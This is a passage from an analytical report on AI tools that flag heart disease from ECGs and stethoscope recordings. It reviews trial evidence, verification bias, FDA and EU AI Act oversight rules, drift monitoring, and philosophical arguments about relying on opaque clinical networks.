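The London research began with an accuracy study, *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence* (2022). Bachtiger, Petri and colleagues recruited 1,050 patients who were attending for an echocardiogram and used an electronic stethoscope to record a short single-lead ECG from each. A version of the Mayo network analysed the recordings. At the best position on the chest, it detected an ejection fraction of 40% or below with 84.8% sensitivity and 69.5% specificity. These were good results for one lead, but trained operators made the recordings, and doctors already had some reason to order a heart scan for every patient.

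*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) then tested what happens when family doctors get the device. The trial randomised 205 British practices with about 1.55 million registered patients. Ninety-six received the stethoscopes and training in how to use them. The stethoscopes also checked for atrial fibrillation and valve disease. After 12 months, those practices had diagnosed heart failure no more often than the others. The ratio of the two rates was 0.94, with an uncertainty range of 0.86 to 1.02.

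The previous August, newspapers had reported a different result from the same trial. Based on a conference talk, they said the stethoscope doubled diagnoses of heart failure. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains the discrepancy in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). The talk compared only the patients doctors used the device on to similar patients at the other practices. The examined patients were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure, 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times as likely to be diagnosed with valve disease.

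Lumley objects that this comparison is no longer randomised. A doctor is more likely to use the stethoscope when the patient seems to have a heart problem, whereas the comparison patients needed only to have seen a clinician in person at least once. The researchers matched the two groups on recorded facts, but a doctor's suspicion may not be in the record. They could also link only about half of the examined patients to the necessary data.

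A rough calculation supports him. If the device really multiplied detection by 2.33 among the patients examined, the ratio for whole practices should have been

1 + s × (2.33 − 1)

where s is the share of a practice's expected heart failure cases who were among the examined patients. Doctors examined 12,725 people, or 1.8% of those registered. If they had only average risk, the ratio would be 1.02, at the very edge of the trial's range. But the device was meant for people with breathlessness, fatigue or swollen legs. If their risk was five times the average, s would be about 9% and the ratio 1.12, well outside the range. Unless the examined patients were at surprisingly ordinary risk, the figure of 2.33 is probably too high.

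The 1.8% also reflects how little the practices used the device. After a year, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it only rarely, according to the British Heart Foundation, which helped pay for the trial. Kelshiker told Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, that the device added steps and connected poorly with electronic records. Pillay reports that clinicians had to enter results by hand and ranked a connection to their records above payment as a way to increase use.

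TRICORDER is therefore good evidence that handing out stethoscopes does not increase diagnoses, but weak evidence about the effect of doctors using them regularly. Imperial attributes the null result to low use. That may be right, but the evidence that regular use would help comes mainly from the unrandomised comparison.

### The EchoNext trials

EchoNext's silent run showed that it could flag patients whose doctors had not scanned them, but did not test whether alerting the doctors would help. A trial called SAGE is testing this in eight emergency departments and would end in 2026, Physics World reported. The 45-year-old man who later had a heart transplant was one of its patients, according to NewYork-Presbyterian. His case shows what a timely alert can do, but it can't establish whether alerts help patients overall.

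Another trial, in Montreal, gives EchoNext's output to health professionals ranging from medical students to doctors. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Harnessing ECG Artificial Intelligence for Rapid Treatment and Accurate Identification* describes it as randomised but limited to one centre.

A trial of the Mayo network's commercial version at several American hospitals was terminated in May 2025 with 11,610 people enrolled, according to BiotechHunter's *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software*. Trials stop early for many reasons, including lack of money and lack of effect, so the termination alone is not evidence for or against the network.

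### Missed cases that nobody looks for

Doctors scan a much smaller share of unflagged patients than of flagged ones, and EAGLE shows how many cases missed by the AI can go undetected as a result. The counts below are for patients whose clinicians saw the results, and they are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 692 | 10,881 |
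| Had an echocardiogram | 343 | 1,880 |
| New diagnosis, ejection fraction 50% or below | 135 | 108 |

The network flagged 135 of the 243 known cases, a sensitivity of 56%. But about 9,000 unflagged people had no scan. If weak hearts were as common in unscanned patients as in scanned ones within both the flagged and unflagged groups, there would have been about 272 cases among the flagged patients and 625 among the rest. The sensitivity would then be 272/897, or 30%.

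Statisticians call this distortion verification bias. It makes a network look more sensitive than it is, because the missed cases never enter the count. The true figure for EAGLE probably lies between 30% and 56%, since doctors presumably scanned the unflagged patients who worried them most. (Both figures are for hearts at 50% or below. The Mayo team had trained the network to find much weaker ones, which it should catch more often.)

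Researchers can avoid the bias by scanning everyone. *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction* tested the Mayo network this way in 4,277 adults from two Russian cities. At the original cut-off, the network's sensitivity for an ejection fraction of 35% or below was 26.9%, which is consistent with detecting about 7 of 26 cases. Its sensitivity at the Mayo Clinic was 86.3%.

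Verification bias can't fully explain that drop, because specificity rose at the same time, from 85.7% to 97.4%. The Russians' scores were evidently lower, so the original cut-off was too high for them. Bachtiger's team quotes a sensitivity of 80.8% and a specificity of 67.3% for a Russian population, presumably the same one at a lower cut-off. A clinic that used the network at its original cut-off would have missed most patients with weak hearts, and could have discovered this only by scanning people the network had cleared.

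Much of the newer evidence has the same limitation. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* reports a sensitivity of 84.5% in 13,960 American patients, and a weak heart in only 1.6% of those with a negative result. But all of these patients had an echocardiogram as part of their care, so the study can't show how many cases the network would miss in people no doctor had thought to scan.

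### Unneeded tests, anxiety and overdiagnosis

Blood tests or scans showed that two-thirds of the people whom the TRICORDER stethoscope flagged for heart failure did not have it. The British Heart Foundation acknowledges that this could cause needless anxiety and tests, and the researchers advise against using the device for routine checks in healthy people.

In a small 2026 study, an AI stethoscope detected more valve disease than an ordinary one but also raised more false alarms. Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, reports that in 357 patients aged 50 or over, the AI stethoscope had a sensitivity of 92.3%, compared with 46.2% for the ordinary one, and a specificity of 86.9%, compared with 95.6%. Only 13 patients had valve disease that could be heard, so the AI stethoscope found about 12 of them instead of 6 and raised about 45 false alarms instead of 15.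 Some of the researchers worked or had worked for the manufacturer, and study staff, not family doctors, used the device.

In EAGLE, clinicians who saw the AI results ordered only about 10 more echocardiograms per 1,000 patients than those providing usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. They scanned about 17% of unflagged patients, the same share as under usual care, so negative results do not seem to have falsely reassured them.

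Anxiety is harder to measure, and it may be harder to relieve when the signal is imperceptible. If a shadow on an X-ray turns out to be harmless, a doctor can show the patient what it was, but if a network flags a patient whose echocardiogram is then normal, the doctor can't explain what the network detected. The doctor also can't honestly give the patient the all-clear, because people with such false alarms later develop weak hearts more often than unflagged people do.

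Unlike a false alarm, overdiagnosis finds a real abnormality, but one that would never have caused trouble, so treating it can only do harm. Of the five extra diagnoses per 1,000 people in EAGLE, about two were of mildly weakened hearts, with an ejection fraction between 41% and 50%. Some of those people may have benefited from early treatment, and others may never have become ill without it. Doctors cannot tell these two groups apart, because a treated patient who stays well looks the same in both cases.

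Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis only by following both randomised groups for years. If a network only finds disease sooner, the usual-care group should eventually have as many diagnoses as the group screened by the network. If it never does, that suggests some of the extra diagnoses were unnecessary. EAGLE's 90-day follow-up was far too short to estimate overdiagnosis.

### Using health records to choose whom to screen

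Screening only people who are more likely to be ill can reduce these costs. *An artificial intelligence model demonstrates the potential for improving the efficiency* (Xi, 2026) describes a model that combines health records with ECGs to select and screen patients for structural heart disease.

Selecting patients before screening could reduce false alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, 120 of whom have a weak heart, screening everyone with the Mayo network would produce about 1,517 flags, 104 of them correct. If a program first used health records to pick out 2,000 people who included 80% of the cases, the network would produce about 355 flags, 83 of them correct. The share of correct flags would rise from 7% to 23%, and the clinic would need only a fifth as many ECGs, but it would miss 21 more people with weak hearts.

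The real gain would probably be smaller, because the two steps overlap. A program working from records will favour older people, and an ECG network also responds partly to age, so that part of the network's signal is much less useful among the people the program selects. People who rarely see a doctor have little in their records, so the program may also miss those whose disease is most likely to have gone unnoticed.

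An English trial by Hill and colleagues suggests that identifying high-risk patients is not enough. A machine-learning program picked out patients at high risk of atrial fibrillation so that clinics could invite them for tests. The review *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that 5.63% of the high-risk patients in the screening group received a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm disorder, compared with 4.93% under usual care. That difference could easily be due to chance. The figure was 9.41% among those who had the tests, but as in TRICORDER, people who completed the process may have differed from the rest from the start. The review nonetheless lists this trial among seven in which AI "consistently improved diagnostic rates".

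## What do regulators require when a clinician cannot check the result?

An American company can sell an ECG network without running a trial like EAGLE, but it needs the FDA's permission. That depends mostly on accuracy tests using stored records and on the label's information for doctors. American law includes a test of whether a clinician can check a program's reasoning, but the test doesn't apply to software that reads ECGs, X-rays or retinal photographs.

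### Independent review in American law

In 2016, Congress took some software that advises clinicians out of the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers don't need FDA clearance. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets four conditions, and the software must meet all of them:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a system such as an ECG machine.
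- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these conditions. It counts an ECG waveform as a pattern, so software that looks for structural abnormalities in one is a device. Software that analyses an X-ray, or any other image taken for a medical purpose, is also a device. EchoNext and the retinal risk scores are therefore devices because of their input alone, whether or not a doctor can review the basis of a flag.

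How the FDA treats a program can depend more on its input than on its prediction. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test, as long as it meets the other conditions. A company that made the same prediction from a retinal photograph would need the agency's permission. This distinction seems sensible, because a doctor knows roughly what high blood pressure adds to a patient's risk but doesn't know what the photograph adds.

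The five-measurement model for weak hearts, from Hughes and colleagues, is harder to classify. Software that takes the measurements from the tracing is a device. If a doctor takes them with a ruler and types them in, the software may not be analysing a pattern. One of the FDA's examples is a program that uses ST-segment changes copied from an ECG report, and the agency faults it for reasons other than its input. The five-measurement model could still count as a device because it gives a specific diagnosis, or because the medical literature contains too little about a lead that clinicians often ignore.

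A network like EchoNext would presumably fail the independent-review condition even if that were the only obstacle. The FDA recommends that developers describe the inputs, general method, training data and validation results in plain language, which a company could do without explaining a single flag. But the agency also wants doctors to understand how the software's logic applied to their particular patient. In another of the agency's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails partly because it doesn't show doctors which key variables influenced its recommendation. EchoNext couldn't show them either, because nobody can name the variables that make it flag a normal-looking ECG.

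The four conditions are law, but the FDA's guidance on interpreting them is not binding, and developers may meet them in other ways. The agency revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA made the revision without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation" and promote innovation in AI. The revised guidance still treats images and waveforms as inputs that make software a device.

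The FDA now says that software for time-critical decisions fails the independent-review condition, because a hurried doctor has no time for that review and is more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

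### The evidence behind three clearances

Anumana, which sells the Mayo Clinic's network, and Pathway Labs, which sells EchoNext, both used the 510(k) route. This route requires a company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Both companies compared their products with Viz HCM, which checks ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that makes the heart muscle abnormally thick.

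Viz HCM had no predecessor, so the FDA created a new class of device for it. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* sets binding conditions for the whole class. The developer must test the software on data from at least three geographically diverse sites that supplied none of the training data. It must also report results for each site, relevant patient group and type of recording equipment, and assess whether users might misinterpret the output. These conditions require proper external validation, which many published networks have never had, but not an explanation of why the network flags an ECG or evidence that patients benefit.

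| | Viz HCM | Anumana | EchoNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | Ejection fraction of 40% or below | Structural heart disease |
| Test recordings | 3,196 | 13,960 | 102,219 |
| Sites | 3 hospitals | 4 health systems | 4 health systems |
| Share with the condition | 9.1% | 7.9% | 34.8% |
| Sensitivity | 68.4% | 84.5% | 73.7% |
| Specificity | 99.1% | 83.6% | 75.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 13.7% (if 0.2% of patients have it) | 30.5% | 61.6% |

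Anumana's software had to exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, according to its clearance documents (FDA, 2023). The company started with 16,000 records, but the software's own quality checks rejected 2,040, about one in eight, so the accuracy figures cover only the rest.

The FDA received Pathway Labs' application on 2 February 2026 and cleared EchoNext on 8 June (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). FDA's published summary (2026) states that EchoNext met every target set before testing, but doesn't list the targets. EchoNext's sensitivity for a severely thickened heart wall was 48.2%, so the target for that condition can't have been higher than that. The summary calls the study "retrospective" (using existing records) in one place and "prospectively enrolled" (recruiting patients first) in another, so it is unclear how the company collected the data.

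EchoNext was tested on patients who had an echocardiogram within 30 days of the ECG, and a third of them had structural heart disease. That high proportion is the main reason its positive predictive value was as high as 61.6%. In a clinic where only 10% of patients had structural heart disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 25%.

### Results by patient group

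The three summaries give very different amounts of detail about patient groups. For Viz HCM, the FDA published the number of cases caught and missed in each group, so anyone can see that the software caught 75.0% of cases in men and 61.2% in women. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the agency still allowed the software onto the market.

The EchoNext summary reports acceptable performance for every age, sex, race and make of ECG machine, but gives no figures. About a quarter of the test patients don't appear in any of the four racial and ethnic categories it lists.

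Anumana's summary reports that differences between racial groups were "not statistically significant", but the statistic it tested can hide an important kind of difference. It compared groups by their diagnostic odds ratio:

odds ratio = sensitivity/(1 − sensitivity) × specificity/(1 − specificity)

The network's overall diagnostic odds ratio is about 28. Suppose sensitivity is 90% and specificity 75% in one group, and the two figures are reversed in another. The ratio is 27 in both groups, since (90/10) × (75/25) equals (75/25) × (90/10). A test comparing the ratios would find no difference, although the network misses 10% of cases in the first group and 25% in the second. Researchers found this kind of shift between racial groups in chest X-ray models. It may not exist in Anumana's network, but readers can't check because the summary gives no sensitivity for any racial group.

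### The wording on the label

The Anumana label says that the software is not a "stand-alone diagnostic device" and that doctors should combine it with their own judgement. EchoNext's label says that doctors should not use it in place of a full evaluation or rely on it "to make or confirm diagnosis". These restrictions make sense for a weak heart because an echocardiogram can diagnose it.

The conditions for the whole class go further, requiring every label to say that the output "may not be sufficient as the sole basis for further testing". This is much harder to follow, because the flag may be the doctor's only reason to order a scan for a patient with no symptoms and a normal-looking ECG. The FDA's definition of the class also describes the software as "the basis for further testing". A doctor can satisfy both statements by scanning only flagged patients who have some other warning sign,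 but those are the patients for whom the network adds least.

Labels must also warn doctors not to rule out follow-up because of a negative result. In EAGLE, the Mayo network's report recommended no further testing after a negative result, which is close to what the labels now warn against.

Companies have to test whether users understand the label. All sixteen clinicians who tried Viz HCM understood that they should not use it to make a diagnosis, and fifteen people tried EchoNext without error. But even if the true error rate were 18%, a test of fifteen people would produce no errors about one time in twenty. These tests also show only that people understand the label, and doctors in a busy clinic may understand it and still rely on the flag.

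Publicity for EchoNext goes beyond what the FDA has authorized. A statement on NewYork-Presbyterian's website says "we are able to diagnose" conditions that the human eye can't, although the label rules out diagnosis. NewYork-Presbyterian (2026) and Pathway Labs both call EchoNext "FDA-approved". The FDA reserves approval for a more demanding process, usually for higher-risk devices, and its letter to the company states only that EchoNext is substantially equivalent to products already on sale.

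### How cleared tools reach doctors

Anumana's software has no screen of its own. A hospital connects it to its medical records or ECG storage system, which sends in each tracing and displays the result. Innolitics' *ECG-AI Low Ejection Fraction (LEF) 12-Lead algorithm (1010)* (2025) lists three possible results: low ejection fraction detected, not detected, or error. The doctor doesn't see a probability, so a patient just over the threshold looks the same as one the network scored at 98%.

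EchoNext also gives yes-or-no answers, one for structural heart disease and others for specific conditions. It first became available through OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinicians, and Pathway Labs is now offering it nationally, according to Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval*. Pathway Labs says over half of American clinicians regularly use OpenEvidence.

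The British stethoscope trial showed that doctors may not use a tool even when they have access to it. If they have to submit each ECG to a separate platform, they will probably do so mostly for patients who already worry them. EchoNext's silent run at NewYork-Presbyterian, by contrast, analysed ECGs whether or not anyone suspected a problem. Connecting the platform to the hospital's own systems would come closer to that. It would also suit the patients most likely to benefit from an imperceptible signal, since doctors see nothing in their ECGs that would prompt them to request the analysis.

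### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Medical software falls into this class if it needs an independent body's assessment before sale, as most diagnostic software does.

Article 14 begins by requiring developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Developers can build the necessary measures into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. (The article's last paragraph requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications and doesn't concern medicine.)

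The fourth paragraph lists what the person overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Can they do it without perceiving the signal? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Partly, from test results and the records of many patients |
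| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Yes, though this doesn't reveal which answers are wrong |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly, using the interpretation tools available | Partly, as a change in the patient's risk |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Yes, but the recording gives them no grounds for doing so |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Yes |

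A doctor can interpret a flag correctly, in the sense of clause (c), without knowing what caused it. The doctor only needs a fair idea of the patient's risk beforehand and to know that a flag from Anumana's network multiplies the odds of a weak heart by about five, given the accuracy in the network's clearance documents. Anumana's *Instructions for Use ECG Low Ejection Fraction Tool (ELEFT)* (2020), written for an earlier version, similarly recommend that doctors consider the patient's history and symptoms along with the tool's accuracy. Clause (c) mentions interpretation tools only as an example, so it doesn't seem to require a developer to show what in the ECG led to the flag.

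Clause (d) is easy to satisfy formally, since any doctor can ignore a message, but to use that freedom well, a doctor must know which messages to ignore. Cardiologists who were free to overrule EchoNext seem to have made the results worse. Information from outside the ECG, such as a normal echocardiogram the month before, could have given them better reasons to overrule it.

Software that reads one ECG at a time is technically easy to stop. Knowing when to stop it is harder and depends on the monitoring in clause (a). A single doctor who sees a few flags a month is unlikely to notice that a network has become less accurate, but a hospital that pools its results might.

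The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not bind medical devices yet. They were due to apply from August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. Products on sale before then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The 2028 date is uncertain for medical devices because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate reform that would remove them from the Act's direct requirements and leave their AI rules mainly to medical device law.

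### Monitoring after a product is on sale

A network can become less accurate without changing, for instance when a hospital buys new ECG machines or starts treating a different mix of patients. This is called performance drift. EchoNext's weights are locked, so it can't adapt to such changes.

In the United States, manufacturers must report serious harm that their device may have caused, run a quality system that corrects known faults, and review and document any design change. The clearance letters repeat these duties. But the conditions for this class of device don't require a company to measure accuracy again after clearance, either overall or for separate groups of patients.

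Harm reports are a poor way to detect drift in a network whose signal nobody can see. If the network misses a weak heart and the patient develops heart failure two years later, the doctor has no obvious reason to connect the two. A false alarm usually ends with a normal scan, which inconveniences the patient but doesn't injure them.

A hospital could detect some kinds of drift by counting. If the share of patients flagged doubles after it installs new ECG machines, or fewer scans of flagged women find disease, something has probably changed. Missed cases are much more expensive to count. In the earlier screening example, where 3% of people had a weak heart, the Mayo network missed 41 cases among about 8,350 people it didn't flag. A hospital would need to scan about 2,000 people with negative results to find ten missed cases, and several times that many to compare racial groups.

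Under American law, a manufacturer can have the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a network and then make those changes without a new application. FDA (2025) cleared such a plan for Anumana's network. Each new version must have sensitivity and specificity at least as high as the last, and at least one of them must improve. The company has to test it on a mixture of old and new patient data, adding at least 20% new data each time.

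The plan is better than leaving updates unchecked, but it has weaknesses. Reusing most of the test data makes it easier for a company to end up with a version that happens to suit the patients in it. A slightly narrower range of uncertainty can count as an improvement, and adding patients alone narrows the range, so a version that is no more accurate could qualify. The published rules apply to the overall figures, which could rise while accuracy fell for a smaller group.

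The same clearance extended the software to two more models of Philips ECG machine. The company supported the extension with software and labelling checks, and the public summary contains no new patient data. Those checks may well be enough, since the original test included another machine from the same series. But differences in signal processing are the suspected reason the Stanford network did so badly in UK Biobank, so even a small test on recordings from the two added models would have been reassuring.

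European law requires more after a product is sold. Medical device rules already require manufacturers to collect and analyse data on their products in use, and the AI Act would add a duty to monitor a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The Act also requires the instructions to report performance for specific groups of people, but only "when appropriate", which leaves developers some room to decide what doctors see.

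## What can oversight mean when the overseer cannot see the evidence?

People who write rules on human oversight usually imagine someone looking at a computer's answer and deciding whether to accept it. This works when a radiologist can see the collapsed lung that a network has flagged. But when a network flags an ECG that looks normal, the doctor has no visible sign to check the answer against.

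### The cost of blind overrides

Suppose a network gives yes-or-no answers and is right in a share a of cases. A doctor reverses a share q of the answers, and the choice has nothing to do with whether the network was right. Each reversal turns a right answer into a wrong one or the other way round, so the accuracy becomes

a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q

EchoNext scored 77% in its reader study. If a doctor blindly reversed a fifth of its answers, the score would fall to about 66%, because about 15 of every 20 reversed answers would have been right and only about five wrong. Blind reversals lower the score more when the network is more accurate. At 95% accuracy, reversing a fifth of the answers would lower the score by 18 percentage points.

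The cardiologists who could see EchoNext's output scored 69%. They could have got about that score by reversing 15% of its answers at random, or by reversing a quarter of them when only a third of those were wrong. In the second case, they would have been better than chance at spotting errors, since only 23% of all the answers were wrong, but their reversals would still have lowered accuracy. Reversals raise accuracy only if the network is wrong in more than half of the cases the doctor picks.

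Doctors may not realise how demanding that standard is. The philosopher Alex John London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at such tasks and undervalue statistical methods.

Screening needs a different calculation, because missing a weak heart is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. When 3% of people have a weak heart, about 84% of the Mayo network's flags are false alarms. But a doctor who dismissed every flag as probably wrong would miss every case the network had found. The doctor should ask whether a 16% chance of a weak heart justifies a scan.

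### What the doctor knows and the network doesn't

Doctors can add most by using information the network didn't have, such as symptoms, medical history and other tests. A flag from Anumana's network multiplies the odds of a weak heart by about five, and a negative result divides them by slightly more than five. The table applies these figures to two imaginary patients.

| Patient | Chance of a weak heart before the ECG | If flagged | If not flagged |
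|---|---|---|---|
| No symptoms | 1% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Breathless, with swollen legs | 20% | 56% | 4% |

The breathless patient with a negative result is almost as likely to have a weak heart as the flagged patient with no symptoms, so a doctor who scans one has little reason not to scan the other. The doctor can work this out without seeing any sign of a weak heart in either ECG.

This calculation assumes that the symptoms and the ECG provide separate evidence. Age often isn't separate evidence, because EchoNext receives the patient's age and other networks can estimate it from the tracing. A doctor who discounts a flag because the patient is young may therefore be counting age twice.

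A hospital could test whether its doctors' overrides help by scanning a random sample of the patients whose flags they dismissed. If weak hearts were as common in that sample as among the flagged patients the doctors chose to scan, their reasons for dismissing flags did not separate the sick from the healthy. EAGLE's results hint at this, but the trial did not scan the patients whose flags were dismissed.

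### Relying on a network nobody understands

Some philosophers argue that doctors don't need to see the evidence if a network has proved reliable. London made this case in 2019. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch, who disagree with him, quote his claim that opaque decisions are "commonplace in medicine". For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed this was false.

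London wants doctors to use even an accurate program only for the task on which researchers have tested it, and hospitals to adopt it only after trials have compared it with usual care. Few of the networks that detect imperceptible signals would meet the second condition today.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give this position a philosophical basis that they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence for that:

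- tests against known answers and experimental data
- checks that a result isn't an artefact of how someone built the model
- a record of successes and failures in use
- the judgement of experts

Explaining the network's output may not settle the matter, because the program that produces the explanation may itself be opaque and need explaining. This is a fair objection to saliency maps, but it has less force against replacing the network with a simple model, such as one based on the five ECG measurements that Hughes and colleagues used.

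Durán and Jongsma also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. In their example, an algorithm predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both may accept the prediction, but they can't tell from its accuracy which of them is right.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that a network can be reliable at one time and place and unreliable at another. They imagine one that has correctly learned to suspect serious cancer in people who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, so the network now overestimates their risk, and some of them have surgery they don't need. An ECG network can become unreliable in the same way even if its weights never change, because its patients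 do. Véliz and colleagues add that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment, and that none of the four kinds of evidence would.

A good overall record can also hide unequal errors between groups, like those of the chest X-ray models.

Part of Durán and Jongsma's argument assumes that doctors can check the evidence themselves, which they cannot do when the signal is imperceptible. Using skin cancer as an example, they say doctors can verify such results "in many cases". Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, add that doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. A doctor can look at a mole to make that judgment, but when an ECG looks normal, the doctor can only judge whether the flag fits everything else about the patient. Yet a network is most useful when it finds a weak heart in someone who seems well, and a doctor who rejected every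 surprising flag would miss those cases.

Their main argument holds without this assumption because it is based on the network's record over many patients. Someone can compile that record only if they have the right answers to compare with the network's.

### Explaining a single answer

Developers could instead have the software explain each answer. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current methods can't do this reliably for individual patients, and recommend relying mainly on rigorous internal and external validation. According to Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, the objection is that users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular patient, so they rely on intuition.

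Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, say explainable AI gives doctors "ersatz understanding". The original network still makes the decision, a second program produces a plausible reason for it, and the doctor wrongly feels better informed.

Researchers tested how well saliency maps locate disease on chest X-rays. Harvard Catalyst reports that the maps consistently did worse than radiologists. Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, told The Decoder that the maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual decisions. One suspected cause of their poor performance is that the software stretches a 14-by-14 grid over an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers some 20,000 pixels.

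This test was possible only because radiologists can point to a diseased part of a lung. A saliency map for an imperceptible signal, such as a sign of high sudden-death risk in an ECG, could be just as inaccurate, but the same test could not reveal the error because nobody can point to the part of the ECG that contains the signal.

Cinà and colleagues reply that hospitals don't have to choose between explanation and validation. An explanation might lead developers to discard an implausible model before they pay for a trial. Cinà and colleagues also say the objection applies mainly to images, where a single pixel means nothing. If a program that reads health records highlights a patient's weight and blood sugar, a doctor can judge whether those are sensible reasons.

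A well-known program for pneumonia supports them. It learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The records showed this pattern because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the program to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Testing it on more records of the same kind would have confirmed the pattern, but a doctor who saw asthma listed as a sign of low risk would have been suspicious at once. London concludes instead that the program correctly predicted who dies under current care, and that the mistake would be using it for another purpose.

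An ECG network receives thousands of voltages rather than labelled inputs such as "asthma", and a doctor can't judge whether any of those voltages is a sensible reason for a flag. So for single patients, Ghassemi and colleagues seem to be right about imperceptible signals. Explanations have been more useful for studying a network as a whole. DeGrave and colleagues exposed a shortcut after saliency maps pointed them to the markers on X-rays, and Obermeyer's team found the slurring in lead aVL by altering heartbeats. Both teams treated the explanation as a hypothesis and then tested it.

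*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians working with AI more accurate. That may well be true, but greater accuracy wouldn't show that the explanations were correct. Any explanation, true or false, that persuaded the cardiologists in the EchoNext study to accept all of the AI's answers, including its mistakes, would have raised their score.

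### Reasons a doctor can give a patient

Bjerring and Busch imagine a network that uses hundreds of variables to estimate that a patient, Mary, has a 92% risk of an aggressive breast cancer. Her doctor can tell her that the network has an excellent record but can't explain why her own risk is so high. In a second version, the network ranks removing both breasts above chemotherapy and hormone treatment. Mary would prefer hormone treatment, and nobody can tell her why it ranks so low. Bjerring and Busch conclude that she can't make an informed decision, and that relying on such networks conflicts with the ideal of doctor and patient deciding together. Chan similarly argues that black-box AI compromises proper patient care.

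They also answer London's comparison with ordinary medicine. A family doctor may not understand how a blood test works, but a specialist usually does. Even when nobody knows how a drug works, the doctor can describe who took part in the trials and what happened to them. A network, by contrast, might combine a patient's education, coffee drinking, hair colour and holidays in Italy in a way that makes sense to no one.

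The contrast with drugs seems overstated. As with a drug, a doctor can tell a patient how many people an ECG network was tested on, who they were and how often it was wrong. And a drug trial doesn't explain why the drug worked for one patient and failed for another. But with the network, a doctor can't sensibly guess how a particular patient differs from the people in the test, because nobody knows which differences matter.

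Durán and Jongsma argue that patients lose autonomy when they have no choice of treatment, whether or not the algorithm is opaque. They think a doctor has to explain what each treatment would mean for the patient but doesn't have to explain the algorithm. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, thinks rigorous validation can supply part of the explanation that autonomy requires.

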